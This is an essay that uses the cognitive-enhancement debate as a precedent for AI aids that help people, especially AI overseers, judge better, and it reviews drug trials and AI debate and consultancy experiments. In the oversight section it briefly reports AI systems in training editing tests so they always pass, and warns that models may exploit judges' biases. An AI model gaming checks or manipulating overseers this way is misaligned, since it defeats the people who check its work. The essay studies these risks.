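# The ethics of cognitive enhancement as a precedent for AI tools that improve human judgment

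## What was the debate over cognitive enhancement, and which AI tools resemble its subject?

Cognitive enhancement is the improvement of a mental capacity, such as memory, attention or reasoning, beyond what a person needs to restore or maintain health. A common example is a student with no attention disorder who takes a stimulant before an exam. From the 1990s on, philosophers, doctors and lawyers debated whether healthy people should enhance themselves in such ways. AI tools now offer another way to improve thinking, by advising people, questioning them, pointing out flaws in a piece of work, or arguing both sides of a question. The older debate was mostly about drugs, but much of it concerned what it means to improve someone's judgment by artificial means, so it is a natural source of guidance on these tools.

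### Definitions

Writers on enhancement disagree about how much the term covers. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) define it as the amplification or extension of the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". That definition covers drugs, schooling, memory tricks, pen and paper, search engines and the World Wide Web. They thought that computing had so far improved people's ability to process information more than anything biological had. But they apply their definition loosely. They say that an enhancement improves core capacities rather than narrow skills, yet their survey includes expert systems and symbolic mathematics programs, which by their own account amplify specific skills.

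The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) covers only biomedical means: drugs, surgery, genetic changes, and implants. It defines an enhancement as a biomedical intervention used to improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Whether an intervention is an enhancement therefore depends on its use rather than the technology. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants an edge. The entry acknowledges that electronic tools and intensive training also raise moral questions, but leaves them out because most of the literature does.

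An AI adviser therefore counts as cognitive enhancement under the 2009 definition but not under the Encyclopedia's. Neither definition settles the separate dispute over whether a tool improves its user or only the user's results.

Neuroenhancement, a narrower term, means cognitive enhancement that acts on the brain through drugs or through electrical or magnetic stimulation. Erler and Forlini (2020), in *Neuroenhancement*, also include changes to mood and motivation, and note that some authors extend the word to education and exercise.

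### How the debate began

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the twentieth-century eugenics movement and doping in sport influenced the debate over enhancement from the start. Defenders of enhancement had to explain how their proposals differed from eugenics. Public interest grew in 1993 with *Listening to Prozac*, in which the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described patients on an antidepressant as having become "better than well".

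The debate over cognitive enhancement centred on prescription drugs that healthy people took to concentrate for longer or stay awake. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and mixed amphetamine salts (Adderall) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy and other conditions that cause sleepiness. It is hard to say how many healthy people used them. Erler and Forlini report a review of North American studies in which the share of students using stimulants without a medical need ranged from 2.5% to 55%. In an Australian community sample, the figure was 2.4%. In the Global Drug Survey, an anonymous web survey covering 15 countries, the share of respondents who had used prescription or illegal stimulants for enhancement rose from 4.9% in 2015 to 13.7% in 2017. People who volunteer for a survey about drugs are probably more likely than others to take them,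 so the higher figures may be too high.

The President's Council on Bioethics, a US government advisory body, took up enhancement in January 2002. President George W. Bush had created it by executive order, with the physician Leon Kass as chairman. The Council held twenty-two public sessions on the topic before publishing its report in October 2003. *Beyond Therapy* (2003) covers the choice of children's traits, athletic performance, ageing, memory and mood. It discusses the familiar worries about safety, unfair advantage, unequal access and social pressure, then sets them aside. The Council thought that something might still be wrong with using a drug that was safe, cheap and freely chosen. Its concerns were a lack of humility toward what nature has given, damage to the dignity of human activity, a loss of identity, and the pursuit of shallow substitutes for a good life. It admitted that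 these concerns are hard to put into words, and said that it was pointing to hazards, not predicting them or condemning the technology.

The best-known reply came five years later in *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, a commentary in *Nature* by Greely, Sahakian, Harris and colleagues (2008). Greely and colleagues argued that mentally competent adults should, by default, be allowed to use drugs to enhance their thinking. They grouped the drugs with education, good health habits and information technology as ways our inventive species improves itself. They rejected the charges that such drugs are cheating, unnatural or a form of drug abuse, but were concerned about safety, coercion and fairness. To address these concerns, they proposed research, professional guidelines, public information and limited changes to the law. Two of them declared that they consulted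 for pharmaceutical companies.

By then the participants had split into camps, and Roache and Savulescu (2016) describe three in *Enhancing Conservatism*. Transhumanists welcome technologies that would overcome human biological limits. Bioliberals need not welcome them, but hold that only harm or unfair use can justify a ban. Bioconservatives object morally to biomedical enhancement itself, even when it harms nobody and treats nobody unfairly. The two most prominent bioconservatives are Kass and the political philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects that the drive to remake human nature to suit our desires destroys a sense of human talents as gifts. Julian Savulescu is a leading defender of enhancement, so the labels come from one side of the debate, though the chapter tries to find what is reasonable in the other. It interprets bioconservatives as trusting the accumulated wisdom of earlier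 generations over the judgment of the present one, much as Edmund Burke did in 1790.

Three arguments from this literature bear most directly on AI.

The argument from therapy starts from the idea that medicine is meant to restore or maintain health. Enhancing a healthy person's abilities falls outside that purpose, so patients are not entitled to it, insurers may decline to pay for it, and providers must justify it in a way that doctors treating disease need not.

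The authenticity objection holds that a person who improves by taking drugs becomes less truly themselves, or can less truly call the resulting achievement their own. It starts from the premise that drugs act on a passive subject, who feels the effects without understanding them, whereas study and practice work through steps the learner can follow.

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have, such as a place near the top of a ranking. The argument from positional goods is that if people want sharper minds mainly to get ahead of one another, the benefits cancel out once everyone takes the drug, and they have all accepted its expense and risks for nothing.

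### The AI tools

The AI tools comparable to the drugs are AI aids, which people use to improve their own judgment, rather than systems that decide for them. These aids differ a good deal in what they show the user.

An adviser shows the user a recommendation. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) gives the existing examples of systems that help doctors reach a diagnosis and "robo-advisors" that help with financial planning. Philosophers have proposed more ambitious versions. In 2015, Savulescu and Hannah Maslen suggested an AI that would monitor a person's physiology, mental state and surroundings, warn of likely bias, and recommend the best course of action according to the person's own stated values.

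A Socratic assistant asks questions and leaves the verdict to the user. In 2020, Lara and Deckers proposed one for moral decisions. If someone asked it whether to report a colleague's mistake, it might ask what they think they owe the colleague and whether they would reason the same way about a stranger.

A critic gives the user a list of alleged faults in a piece of work, which may be the user's own or another AI system's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code that AI models had written. The critics also reported some problems that did not exist, so the user still has to check each item.

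In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the user judges between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a version with members of the public in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. For one topic, supersonic passenger flight, each participant first chose whether US policy in the 1970s restrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft (the correct answer) or was confined to exploratory research, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a transcript in which each AI debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. Neither debater knew the participant's initial belief.

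Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for a single answer while the judge asks it questions. The experimenters assign the answer, and in the standard design they assign the wrong one half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the ordinary situation of a person reviewing one model's answer. In both cases the person hears only one side, although ordinary chatbots are not instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time.

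### Why overseers may need help

Much of the research on critics and debate is meant for overseers, the people who check, grade or approve an AI system's work. Developers depend on them during training, because human feedback is one of the main ways to shape a model's behaviour, and companies depend on them when AI agents do real work. But an agent may act faster than anyone can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The overseer may also be unable to reproduce the reasoning they have to assess.

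*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science and hands over a paper with its code. The agent has to make dozens of choices, most with several defensible options, and follow rules that its instructions don't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product by reading it. Mistakes in supervision can also have serious consequences. In badly configured training on programming tasks, AI systems have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and in some cases the dishonesty spread to tasks unrelated to code.

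Overseer augmentation means giving such a person AI aids to help them judge work they could not judge alone. In the same example, Li and colleagues have one AI system, Alice, defend the paper while another, Bob, looks for flaws. Suppose that a modelling assumption is sound if more than half of the published studies in the field support it, and Alice asserts that two-thirds do. If the assumption is in fact unsound, at most half of the studies support it, so Alice has misdescribed at least one-sixth of the studies (two-thirds minus one-half). If Bob picks a study at random from those Alice listed as supportive, the chance that it is a false entry is at least one in four (one-sixth divided by two-thirds). At that rate, ten independent picks would turn up at least one false entry about 94% of the time, so the human can read a handful of studies instead of the whole literature.

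The calculation depends on the human judging each of those studies correctly, and Bob can do little about a judge who misreads them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it, and Carro and colleagues warn that advanced systems may learn to exploit a judge's existing biases. An aid that strengthens an overseer's judgment also gives an AI system a way to influence that judgment.

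### Arguing from precedent

People who use the enhancement debate as a guide to these tools are arguing from precedent. They start with an old case on which people have reached a view, identify the feature that made it objectionable or acceptable, and check whether the new case has that feature. Other similarities are irrelevant. For example, a drug and a chatbot may both help someone pass an exam, but we can't draw a conclusion about the chatbot from that similarity until we have identified what was wrong with the drug.

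Bostrom and Sandberg observe that many elementary schools forbid calculators in lessons meant to teach basic arithmetic but allow them in the higher grades. The objection is to using a calculator for the work the pupil is there to learn. This precedent counts against using an AI critic to mark the faulty steps in an argument in an introductory logic course, where students are learning to find those steps themselves. It does not count against an engineer using the critic to check software before release, because the engineer's task is to catch the faults, and nobody is grading them on doing so without help.

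Nearly everyone agrees that doping in sport is cheating, but most of the difficulty is in identifying which feature makes it wrong. Greely and colleagues consider it cheating because the rules forbid it, which implies that an AI aid is fair wherever the rules permit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bioethicist Thomas Murray holds that the point of sport is the virtuous perfection of natural talents. If that is why doping is wrong, changing the rules would not make it right, and an AI aid could be objectionable in any activity that exists to develop and display a person's own powers, even if the rules allow it.

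## How well do the drugs and the AI aids work?

Arguments about enhancement usually assume that the enhancer works. A pill that does nothing for healthy students raises no question of fairness, and an employer has no reason to require an AI aid that doesn't make overseers more accurate. In controlled experiments, both the drugs and the AI aids have produced modest gains on average.

### The drugs

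*Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (Battleday and Brem, 2015) reviewed studies published between 1990 and 2014. In most studies that used simple tests, modafinil improved executive function, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and hold back impulses. Only half showed gains in attention, learning and memory, and in a few, people became worse at divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas). Results were more consistent on complex tests, where the drug seemed to help attention, executive function and learning. Battleday and Brem criticised the field for relying on simple tests meant for ill people, on which healthy people may already score near the top.

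Their review counts how many studies found an improvement. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can also estimate how large the improvement was, and for modafinil it was small. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) combines 19 placebo-controlled trials of single doses and estimates an effect of 0.10 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). That would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

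In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) analysed 47 studies and estimated the effects of three drugs separately. Modafinil's overall effect was 0.12, with a clear gain only in updating, the ability to replace what is in working memory with newer information (0.28). Methylphenidate had a larger overall effect of 0.21, due to gains in recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and the ability to suppress an automatic response (0.27). The estimate for dextroamphetamine, an ingredient of Adderall, was also 0.21, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect or slight harm. Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement, but their data do not establish this, because their test for the absence of a meaningful effect was inconclusive.

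Even these figures may be too high, because twenty-two published papers lacked usable data and many of them had found no effect. The recall result, methylphenidate's largest, comes from only four studies. An earlier meta-analysis that Roberts and colleagues cite found that modafinil had larger effects on wakefulness, memory and executive function in people who had gone without sleep.

Most of these studies used short tests that isolate one ability. Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, used a harder task. They gave 39 male chess players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine and a placebo on different occasions, and had them play 15-minute games against a computer program adjusted to their strength. On all three drugs, the players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. Across all games,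 they scored no better than on placebo. Modafinil and methylphenidate improved scores only when the researchers adjusted for the length of the game or left out games lost on time, which would count in a real tournament. Only these analyses support the headline of the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology's press release on the trial, *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play*.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, found a similar pattern with a puzzle and distinguished the amount of effort from its quality. Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart, taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, a different one each time. They were then shown 10 or 12 items with different weights and values and had to choose the most valuable combination that fit within a knapsack's weight limit.

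The drugs did not significantly change how often people found the best combination, which was about half the time, and they slightly lowered the value of the combinations people submitted. Yet people on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as people on placebo spent on the hardest. On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, people also made six or seven more moves per puzzle, adding or removing items. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant. On all three drugs, people gained less value per move. Their first full knapsack also shared fewer items with the best one, which suggests they searched less systematically.

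The averages don't show that people who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while people who had been below average tended to rise above it. Chance variation between sessions would pull both groups toward the middle, but would not by itself make them change places. Forty people is a small sample for such a finding, but the result fits an older pattern. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of enhancement methods, describes both modafinil and methylphenidate as helping low performers more than high performers.

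Newer evidence has not made the drugs look more effective. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (2020), a randomised trial of methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine, reports few effects, all small and limited to particular abilities. Large trials of modafinil as a cognitive enhancer may never happen. According to a comment in the University of Oxford's *Review 'smart drug' shows modafinil does enhance cognition* (2015), enhancement falls outside what drug regulators currently consider, so no manufacturer has to prove to them that modafinil improves cognition.

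### Debate and consultancy

Experiments on AI debate before 2025 gave mixed results, as Carro and colleagues recount. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Debate did better when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In a 2024 experiment of this kind by Khan and colleagues, non-expert human judges reached 88% accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that, when no text was hidden from them, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering the questions directly.

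Carro and colleagues' own experiment, which includes the question about supersonic flight, used no hidden text. They recruited about 690 people online and excluded those who failed an attention check or rushed, which left 507. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. One group questioned a consultant. The other four groups read a debate, after which one answered the same question again, one answered a different question on the same topic, one discussed the debate with other participants, and one discussed it with two AI models. The researchers also used the answers they had collected to calculate how groups of three would have voted.

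| What the judges did | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered the same question | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then talked to other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% after the debate, 62.2% after the talk |
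| Read a debate, then talked to two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% after the debate, 57.1% after the talk |
| Majority vote after a debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence after a debate | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The starting figures are low by design. Each participant first chose between two opposing general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. The researchers wanted about half the participants to begin with the false belief, and where the split was too uneven they removed surplus answers at random. They also wrote the false answers to the specific questions to sound plausible. The starting figure of 41.3% in the main debate condition is worse than chance, but it is little guide to how well people judge in general.

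In that condition, 19 of the 92 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who had started with the false belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who had started with the true belief. The overall gain was statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give, and its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

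The two discussion groups also read a debate and answered again before talking to anyone, so they effectively repeated the same experiment. Their gains at that stage were 11 and 4 points, compared with 16 in the main condition, and neither was statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups, the share of correct answers rose from 48% to 59%. Of these 324 people, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect than 16.

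Consultancy did not help. After questioning the consultant, 16 of the 80 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate (58 to 68). The evidence for a difference between the two methods is weaker than their separate results suggest. Their final accuracies differ by nine points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size, and more of the consultancy group started with the right answer.

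Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. For example, someone who had read the debate about US policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People got 58.4% of these related questions right, which was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers note that this is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main condition. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is consistent with the benefit carrying over fully or not at all.

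The highest accuracy came from simulated votes. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three and weighted each person's answer by their confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, a gain of nearly 20 points. The individuals in these groups gained only about 13 points, and voting increased the gain because some of their mistakes cancelled out. Accuracy barely changed when people actually talked to one another, although their average confidence rose from 56 to 71 over the whole session.

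After a debate, confident judges were more likely to be right. In one pooled analysis, accuracy was 61.3% among all the judges and 75.0% among those who were at least 85% confident. A company could accept the confident verdicts and check the others further. But only 28% of the judges were that confident, so most verdicts would still need checking.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. The AI model GPT-4o cited sources in its arguments, and the judges could question it over three rounds. The judges completed 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy, in which the consultant was right about half the time.

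Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Sceptics and people with mainstream views both gained about seven points from debate. With consultancy, sceptics improved by five points, while people with mainstream views became more than seven points less accurate. The sceptics had started out almost as accurate as the others, perhaps because the claims were so specific. Someone can believe that masks work without knowing whether a homemade cloth mask blocks as much as a surgical one.

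Rahman and colleagues also used the Brier score to measure calibration, meaning how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. The score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in each answer, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A perfect judge scores 0, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after hearing a debate, slightly better than someone who always reports 50%, and 0.335 after hearing a consultant, which is much worse.

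Consultants who argued for the wrong answer often misled judges. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time, and only 39.5% of the time among judges with mainstream views. When the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched 74.7% of the time. Judges were not simply deferring to the consultant, since they switched more often when it was right.

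The researchers also used GPT-4o as the judge. Without special instructions, it was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as the human judges. They then gave it descriptions of people like the participants, including their age, education, politics and views on COVID-19, and showed the debaters the same descriptions. Its accuracy rose to 78.5%, higher than the human judges', so it is unclear what a human judge added. Carro and colleagues got more mixed results with AI judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

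### Advice from an AI that is usually right

The consultants in these experiments were wrong about half the time. Ordinary AI assistants are right far more often, and users who know this have good reason to trust them, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies. They told participants that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. It was right on three-quarters of the questions, which covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that few people know.

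In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chat model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, a gain as large as the one in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition. But they would have scored 75% if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

Half of the participants had also read arguments the AI had written for both possible answers, in effect a very short debate. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy. It did help when the AI's own answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. People who read both sides moved less toward the AI's answer. Their confidence was also less well calibrated than the other group's, probably because trusting an AI that is right three times in four is a fairly good policy.

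Recchia and colleagues then read the 72 conversations in which a participant had reached the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20, the AI had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had caught the AI contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together by asking about it in different ways. Catching contradictions would be less useful against an AI that makes consistent mistakes or is deliberately deceptive.

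The second study came closer to paid work. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to research when checking its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for instance, the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of the verbs in the two versions.

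The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, against 74% for those who did not. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Poor advice may be part of the reason, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. Ten other people who used only web search, with no AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of them scored close to 90%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two scored below 60%. With only ten people this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that GPT-4's answers made the freelancers more accurate.

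Research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, including when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and a person who verifies those may come to trust the conclusion as well.

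These findings are less encouraging than those of an influential 2022 experiment, in which the AI researcher Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success could have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while the person knows things that the model does not. Consistent with this, Vaccaro and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that working together tended to beat both the person and the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

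Most of the evidence on AI critics is about whether they help people find faults, not whether they help people reach a better verdict. A critic can make a reviewer less accurate if it reports a problem that doesn't exist and the reviewer rejects good work because of it. Recchia and colleagues came close to testing the effect on verdicts with their research lists, which pointed people to the claims most worth checking. They measured people's final judgments and found no improvement.

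### How the two bodies of evidence compare

The sizes of the effects are hard to compare directly because drug researchers measure gains in standard deviations of test scores, while debate researchers measure them in percentage points of correct answers. A gain of seven percentage points can be many standard deviations or a small fraction of one, depending on how much people's scores vary. Methylphenidate would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th on a typical test. In the two debate experiments, reading a debate added between seven and ten correct answers per hundred.

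AI aids have a much wider range of possible effects than drugs. A stimulant gives its user no new information, but an AI adviser can, which is why people in Recchia and colleagues' first study improved so much on subjects they had not studied. An adviser can also give false information. Wrong consultants persuaded about half of Rahman and colleagues' judges to abandon correct answers, and the drug trials found no harm close to that scale. An average over all cases is therefore less informative for an AI aid than for a drug, because the aid's effect depends on how often the adviser is wrong and whether the user notices.

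People who start out badly seem to benefit most from both the drugs and the AI aids. In Bowman and colleagues' knapsack trial, the weaker performers used their moves better on the drugs, and debate most helped judges who began with a false belief. This is partly arithmetic, since a person who already has the right answer can only stay right or become wrong. But the drugs appear to have made strong performers worse, while debate did little harm to people who began with the right answer. In Carro and colleagues' main condition, only 4 of these 38 people gave it up.

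Both the drugs and the AI aids can make people feel that they are thinking better than they are. Roberts and colleagues note that users believe the drugs are effective, though the evidence so far does not support this, and cite an earlier review that concluded the drugs may lead people to overestimate their own performance. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a "stark discrepancy" between what people expect of the drugs and what they do. Among the AI aids, consultancy raised confidence sharply without improving accuracy, while debate raised both confidence and accuracy. Overconfidence is more dangerous in an overseer than in a student, because an examiner will find the student's mistakes, while the overseer may be the last person to check the work.

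Neither set of experiments closely resembles real use. The drug trials that Roberts and colleagues combined tested single doses in the laboratory, mostly on people in their twenties. Students take the drugs while preparing for exams, partly to manage their mood, and the trials do not show whether a small gain in recall improves grades. Judges in the debate experiments chose between two answers to a short factual question, and Carro and colleagues did not allow them to look anything up. Someone overseeing an AI agent's research project does not have two answers to choose between, and can search the literature or rerun the code. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were simple and that no subject experts had checked them.

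The more realistic experiments tend to give less favourable results. The freelancers who had time, money and the internet gained nothing from their research lists, and the drugs gave no overall advantage in timed chess games or on the knapsack puzzles. Battleday and Brem, however, found modafinil's benefits to be more consistent on complex tests than on simple ones. Even so, these experiments do not support the assumption that laboratory gains will carry over to an office or an exam hall.

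The evidence on AI aids also goes out of date much faster. Modafinil is the same substance today as in the trials of the 1990s, so their results still apply. Developers replace AI models within months, and the models used in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues are already old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should make their advice more useful, but they may also argue better for a wrong answer. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiments, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

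## Does the line between therapy and enhancement apply to AI aids?

In the argument from therapy, the line between therapy and enhancement limits what doctors owe their patients and what insurers must pay for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the line with futility, the point at which doctors may stop treating someone because further treatment won't help. But an enhancement, unlike a futile treatment, by definition improves something, so anyone who wants to exclude it needs another reason, such as a view of what medicine is for or a shortage of money. Hirsch (2025), in *Well-being and enhancement*, gives more weight to shortage, because rich countries that offered enhancements would use up resources while people elsewhere still lack basic care.

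Employers who buy AI aids have limited budgets too, and some of their staff may have a stronger claim to assistance than others. The line between therapy and enhancement could be useful to these employers if they knew where to draw it.

### Three ways of drawing the line

On the professional domain account, a treatment is whatever doctors' standards of care endorse, and an enhancement is whatever doctors have declared to be outside their work. But doctors keep moving this boundary. Historians and sociologists have described how the profession adapts to its society and takes on problems that nobody used to regard as medical. Some writers accept this and hold that medicine has no proper domain beyond what doctors and patients agree on. An enhancement is then just whatever a particular doctor refuses to provide, and that definition doesn't help an insurer decide what to cover.

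The normal function account relies on biology instead. On this account, a healthy person can do what people of the same age and sex typically can. Medicine should bring patients back to the level within that range that their own genes would have given them, and anything more is enhancement. This gives health care a single goal, and doctors can often measure whether they have reached it.

Vaccines are the main difficulty for this account. They can raise a healthy person's resistance to infection above the normal range, yet nearly everyone considers vaccination ordinary medicine. Writers on disability also object, because a device that makes up for an impairment may take its user past the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether powered wheelchairs should slow down and stop at the distance where someone walking would tire, so that they don't enhance their users.

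On the disease-based account, a treatment responds to a disease or disability that a doctor can diagnose. By this standard, vaccines count as medicine because they protect against identifiable diseases. But new diagnoses are easy to invent. Cosmetic surgeons, for example, say they relieve diagnosable psychological suffering, and insurers ask for the diagnosis before they pay. Without a strict theory of disease, the medical profession again decides where to draw the line.

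Some interventions are both therapy and enhancement. Erler and Müller call them therapeutic enhancements, which restore or protect health by taking a person beyond what is normal. Their examples include COVID-19 vaccines and brain implants that let paralysed people control a tablet by thought. Hirsch mentions laser eye surgery, which can correct short sight and leave the patient with better vision than normal.

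### Two short boys

In *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man*, Fox (2005) adapts a hypothetical case from a 1990 article by the paediatricians David Allen and Norman Fost. Nate and Carl are nine years old and equally short, three standard deviations below the average for their age. Doctors expect both to reach five feet as adults. Nate has had a brain tumour that left him without enough growth hormone. Carl produces a normal amount but has short parents. Growth hormone injections would typically add two to four inches to a child's adult height and cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for three to seven years. Without them, both boys can expect the same teasing at school and the same disadvantages at work.

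On the normal function and disease-based accounts, the injections are therapy for Nate and enhancement for Carl. The philosopher Norman Daniels defends this result. As *Ethical issues in enhancement* summarises his view, medical necessity depends on what caused a condition, not on how much suffering it brings, so rebuilding a lost breast is necessary but enlarging a healthy one is not. Daniels bases this on a view of equal opportunity in which medicine should make people "normal competitors, not equal competitors". Many insurers draw a similar line. In a teaching case discussed by Colsman and Sandberg (2018), a doctor starts to explain to a short boy's parents that most companies do not cover the hormone without a diagnosed cause.

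Holtug (1999) replies in *Does justice require genetic enhancements?* that neither boy deserves his disadvantage and both will suffer equally from it. Daniels accepts that society owes something to people with fewer natural advantages within the normal range, but thinks it should compensate them with social goods such as money. Holtug sees no reason to rule out medical help where it would work better. For example, if other children constantly tease a boy because his ears stick out, surgery may be the best help anyone can offer him.

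Fox has a different reason for treating only Nate. A lack of growth hormone also affects the kidneys, blood pressure and sexual development, so the injections repair a fault in Nate's body. In Carl they would override healthy growth, and each one would remind him that he is not tall enough for his parents. The other symptoms are a good reason to treat Nate first, but because he would benefit more, which is not Daniels's reason. If the boys differed only in the cause of their shortness, Fox would have to rely on the value of letting a child grow according to his genes.

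In July 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the drug company Eli Lilly to market its growth hormone for healthy children more than 2.25 standard deviations below average height, roughly the shortest 1%. According to Fox, the agency reasoned that extreme shortness from any cause is evidence of a dysfunction. The New York Times Magazine's *Going to Great Lengths* (2003) quotes the bioethicist Arthur Caplan's warning: "We will start to treat the normal as a disease". Doctors had crossed the line between therapy and enhancement years before. They could already prescribe the drug for unapproved uses, and by 1996 nearly half the children receiving it were short but healthy.

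The cut-off corresponded to an expected adult height of 5 feet 3 inches for boys and 4 feet 11 inches for girls. Fox points out that men and women climb the same stairs and reach for the same shelves, so the agency must have been comparing each child with a group rather than measuring a practical handicap. The choice of group therefore determined who qualified.

### Well-being in place of health

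*When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (Earp, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) defends the welfarist account, which defines an enhancement as any change in a person's body or mind that makes a good life more likely in their circumstances. Under this definition, the cause of the boys' shortness is irrelevant, and both receive an enhancement if the injections would make their lives go better. Most therapy is therefore also a kind of enhancement.

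Weakening a capacity can also be an enhancement. A soldier might take a drug to dull the emotional force of wartime memories, and concert performers take beta blockers to calm ordinary nerves. An AI aid that corrects a bias would likewise weaken a tendency that most people have.

The welfarists can rank interventions without asking whether they are medical. Hirsch reports that they think adding ten IQ points to many people with scores of 70 to 80 would do more good than adding ten to a few people with scores of 60, even if helping the larger group is not medical treatment. They also accept that justice or the interests of others may count against an enhancement.

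Hirsch's main criticism of defining enhancement by well-being is that the definition leaves well-being unexplained. Philosophers variously identify well-being with pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of things that are good for anyone. If it depends on a person's own attitudes, nobody can tell in advance whether an operation is an enhancement, and the same operation may enhance one patient but not another. Hirsch also finds it odd to call the treatment of disease a kind of enhancement, and notes that people may want some enhancements for the good of others, even if the person enhanced is worse off. This last objection is the most serious for overseers, because other people depend on their judgment.

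### The reversal test

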